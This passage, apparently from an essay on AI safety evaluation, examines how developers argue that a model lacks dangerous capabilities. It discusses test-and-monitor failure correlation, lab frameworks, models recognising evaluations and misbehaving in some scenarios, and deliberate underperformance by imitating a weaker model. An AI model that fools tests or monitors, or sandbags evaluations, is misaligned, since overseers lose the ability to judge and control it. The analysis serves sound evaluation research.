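Barrett and colleagues also argue that no set of black-box tests could have been enough. For systems that could cause severe harm, they write, engineers typically have to demonstrate a failure probability of around 10⁻⁹, and no known method does this by black-box testing alone, even for conventional systems. Demonstrating that probability with random tests would take three billion tests without a failure, according to the earlier formula, all drawn from the conditions of real use.

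They don't say whether the probability is per request, per day or per some other unit. The unit matters because at one failure per billion requests, a service with a billion requests a day would fail about once a day. The standard also applies to the harm, and a missing capability is only one of the things that may prevent it. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the tests missed the capability, the same chance that a monitor overlooks its use, and the same chance that access controls then fail to stop the damage. If these failures are independent, the combined probability is 10⁻⁹, even though none of the three estimates required a billion tests.

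It is hard to defend the assumption that the tests and the monitor fail independently, however. A model that can fool the tests may well be able to fool the monitor. If the monitor fails half the time in the cases where the tests were wrong, the combined probability rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times too high. The standard therefore gives a good reason not to rely on tests alone for the most dangerous systems, but test results still have value as part of a larger case. Barrett and colleagues want developers to add other kinds of evidence, such as formal analysis, operating experience and checks on how they build and update their models.

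They also wanted DeepMind to specify when the case would expire. DeepMind had applied it to "immediate successors" within four months, but set no measurable conditions. The case relied on the absence of planning, awareness of context and an understanding of other minds, yet these abilities make a model more useful, so the company was working to improve them.

### What laboratories did in 2026

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, sets a lower threshold for stealth than the 2025 case did. It introduces a level for models that have enough awareness, and enough ability to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. Models at this level get periodic risk assessments, which may consider their propensities and Google's defences as well as their capabilities.

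The framework is company policy, not law. A finding of absence is very important under it because Google deems a model's risk acceptable if it assesses that the model has reached none of the listed levels. Google requires a safety case, which is a written argument about safety, only when a model reaches one of the higher, "critical" levels, so a finding that a capability is absent may rest on the assessment alone.

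Google says it seeks to apply suitable scaffolding, computing time and "other augmentations" in these assessments. It doesn't specifically require fine-tuning on the dangerous task, which *Safety Cases* treats as the gold standard. Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to allow for progress before the next full assessment.

Testers can give a model extensive tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a terminal, a code editor and standard penetration-testing software for one developer's cybersecurity tests. The tasks included 23 private hacking challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines.

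Anthropic separates ability from refusal by testing a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that this version was "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation" to influence public opinion, and that the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only result is evidence of inability, while the refusal is evidence of unwillingness. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version in the same kind of test for Mythos 5.1. Removing refusals is a weaker form of elicitation than training a model to do the task, so these results provide little evidence of what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning.

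In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that a model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, but acknowledged that it lacked "high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities". Its safety argument didn't depend on inability alone, because Anthropic also relied on monitoring and on evidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals.

The leading developers have largely stopped claiming that their strongest models lack offensive cyber skills. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold and that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can do this without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI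 therefore bases its case for releasing Astra on safeguards, as Anthropic does for Fable 5.

Such control arguments work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. According to Google, anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove safeguards trained into a model or deployed with it. A claim that a downloadable model lacks a capability therefore has to cover fine-tuning, while a claim about a hosted service only has to cover what the service allows. A host can also withdraw a model if someone discovers a better scaffold. A developer can't recall published weights, so it needs a larger safety margin at release.

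### Models that recognise tests

Recent models more often show signs of knowing when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a November 2026 post, reports more such signs in that model. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models sometimes recognised simulated scenarios as evaluations. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated tester tried harder to provoke them.

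A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions even after reasoning that the situation was artificial, often because it treated the test as a puzzle with an unconventional solution. Those experiments measured propensity, and recognising a test isn't evidence that a model is deliberately failing it. But a model that can tell tests from real use has the information it would need to fail them deliberately. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

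### The case for behavioural evidence

Safety decisions concern real or plausible attackers, who have limited money, time and skill. If a developer tries harder to elicit the capability than these attackers could and still fails, that is direct evidence that the attackers would fail too. Some unknown string of tokens might still unlock the capability, but this matters little if nobody has a realistic way to find it.

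Developers have to compare their own effort with the combined effort of all attackers, because one attacker can publish a working method for the rest. Google acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing them, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. Cheap fine-tuning also weakens the argument that a downloadable model lacks a capability, since it restored capabilities in the filtered protein models.

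A safety margin can allow for methods that testers haven't thought of. *Safety Cases* suggests testing easier versions of a dangerous task to see how far a model is from completing the real one. Suppose an attack has ten stages, the model gets stuck at the second, and no past improvement in scaffolding has helped a model advance more than two stages. The developer then has some reason to expect that next year's scaffolds won't make the model dangerous. This reasoning works if the model is weak, but fails if it is imitating a weaker model, because its low score then reflects the ability it is imitating rather than its own.

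Poor results are stronger evidence that a capability is absent when they come from methods that miss different things. On the password-locked and circuit-broken models, for example, prompting and fine-tuning each succeeded where the other did poorly. If a model fails under both, and also fails with tools and without refusal training, there are fewer ways the capability could have gone undetected. Ten variants of one prompt would add much less evidence because they tend to miss the same things, just as nine tests with configuration files counted as about one.

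How much to worry about concealment also depends on the model's history. A small model that nobody trained to hide anything, and that shows no sign of recognising tests, gives little reason for suspicion. *Safety Cases* mentions GPT-2 as a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model that has undergone unlearning deserves more suspicion, because its developer trained it to do badly on the kind of question testers ask.

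### A claim that states its limits

Suppose a developer has used unlearning on a model with eight billion parameters and plans to publish the weights with the statement "This model has no offensive cyber capability." With invented figures, a properly limited version might read:

> Within the limits below, we estimate that model U, version 2.1, writes working exploits for memory errors in C programs at most 2 percentage points more often than model R. We trained R with the same design and data as U's original model, but left out every document that our security filter flagged. An exploit works if it takes control of the program in our sandbox. We tested 400 programs that we had not used to choose our methods. With the best method we found for each model, U succeeded on six and R on four, which puts the 95% upper limit on the difference just below 2 points. We judge R's 1% success rate acceptable.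 The claim covers people who have U's weights and can see all its output. They may use any prompt, connect the model to a terminal and a search engine, or fine-tune it. Their budget is one million sampled tokens per program and $5,000 for fine-tuning, ten times what we expect a criminal group to spend. We gave U and R the same budget and searched for the best prompts and training settings separately for each. We found no larger gap with $50 or $500 of fine-tuning. The claim does not cover anyone who has a copy of the original model. We assume that nobody with this budget has a much better method than ours. As a check, another team hid the same skill in ten models of this size, and our methods recovered it in nine. The claim expires on 30 June 2027, or sooner if the cost of fine-tuning halves, if someone publishes a method that recovers the skill from the tenth model, or if anyone finds a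 prompt or tool within the budget that takes U more than 2 points above R. It does not apply to later versions of U. We cannot recall the weights, so people who rely on this claim should check our website to see whether it has lapsed.
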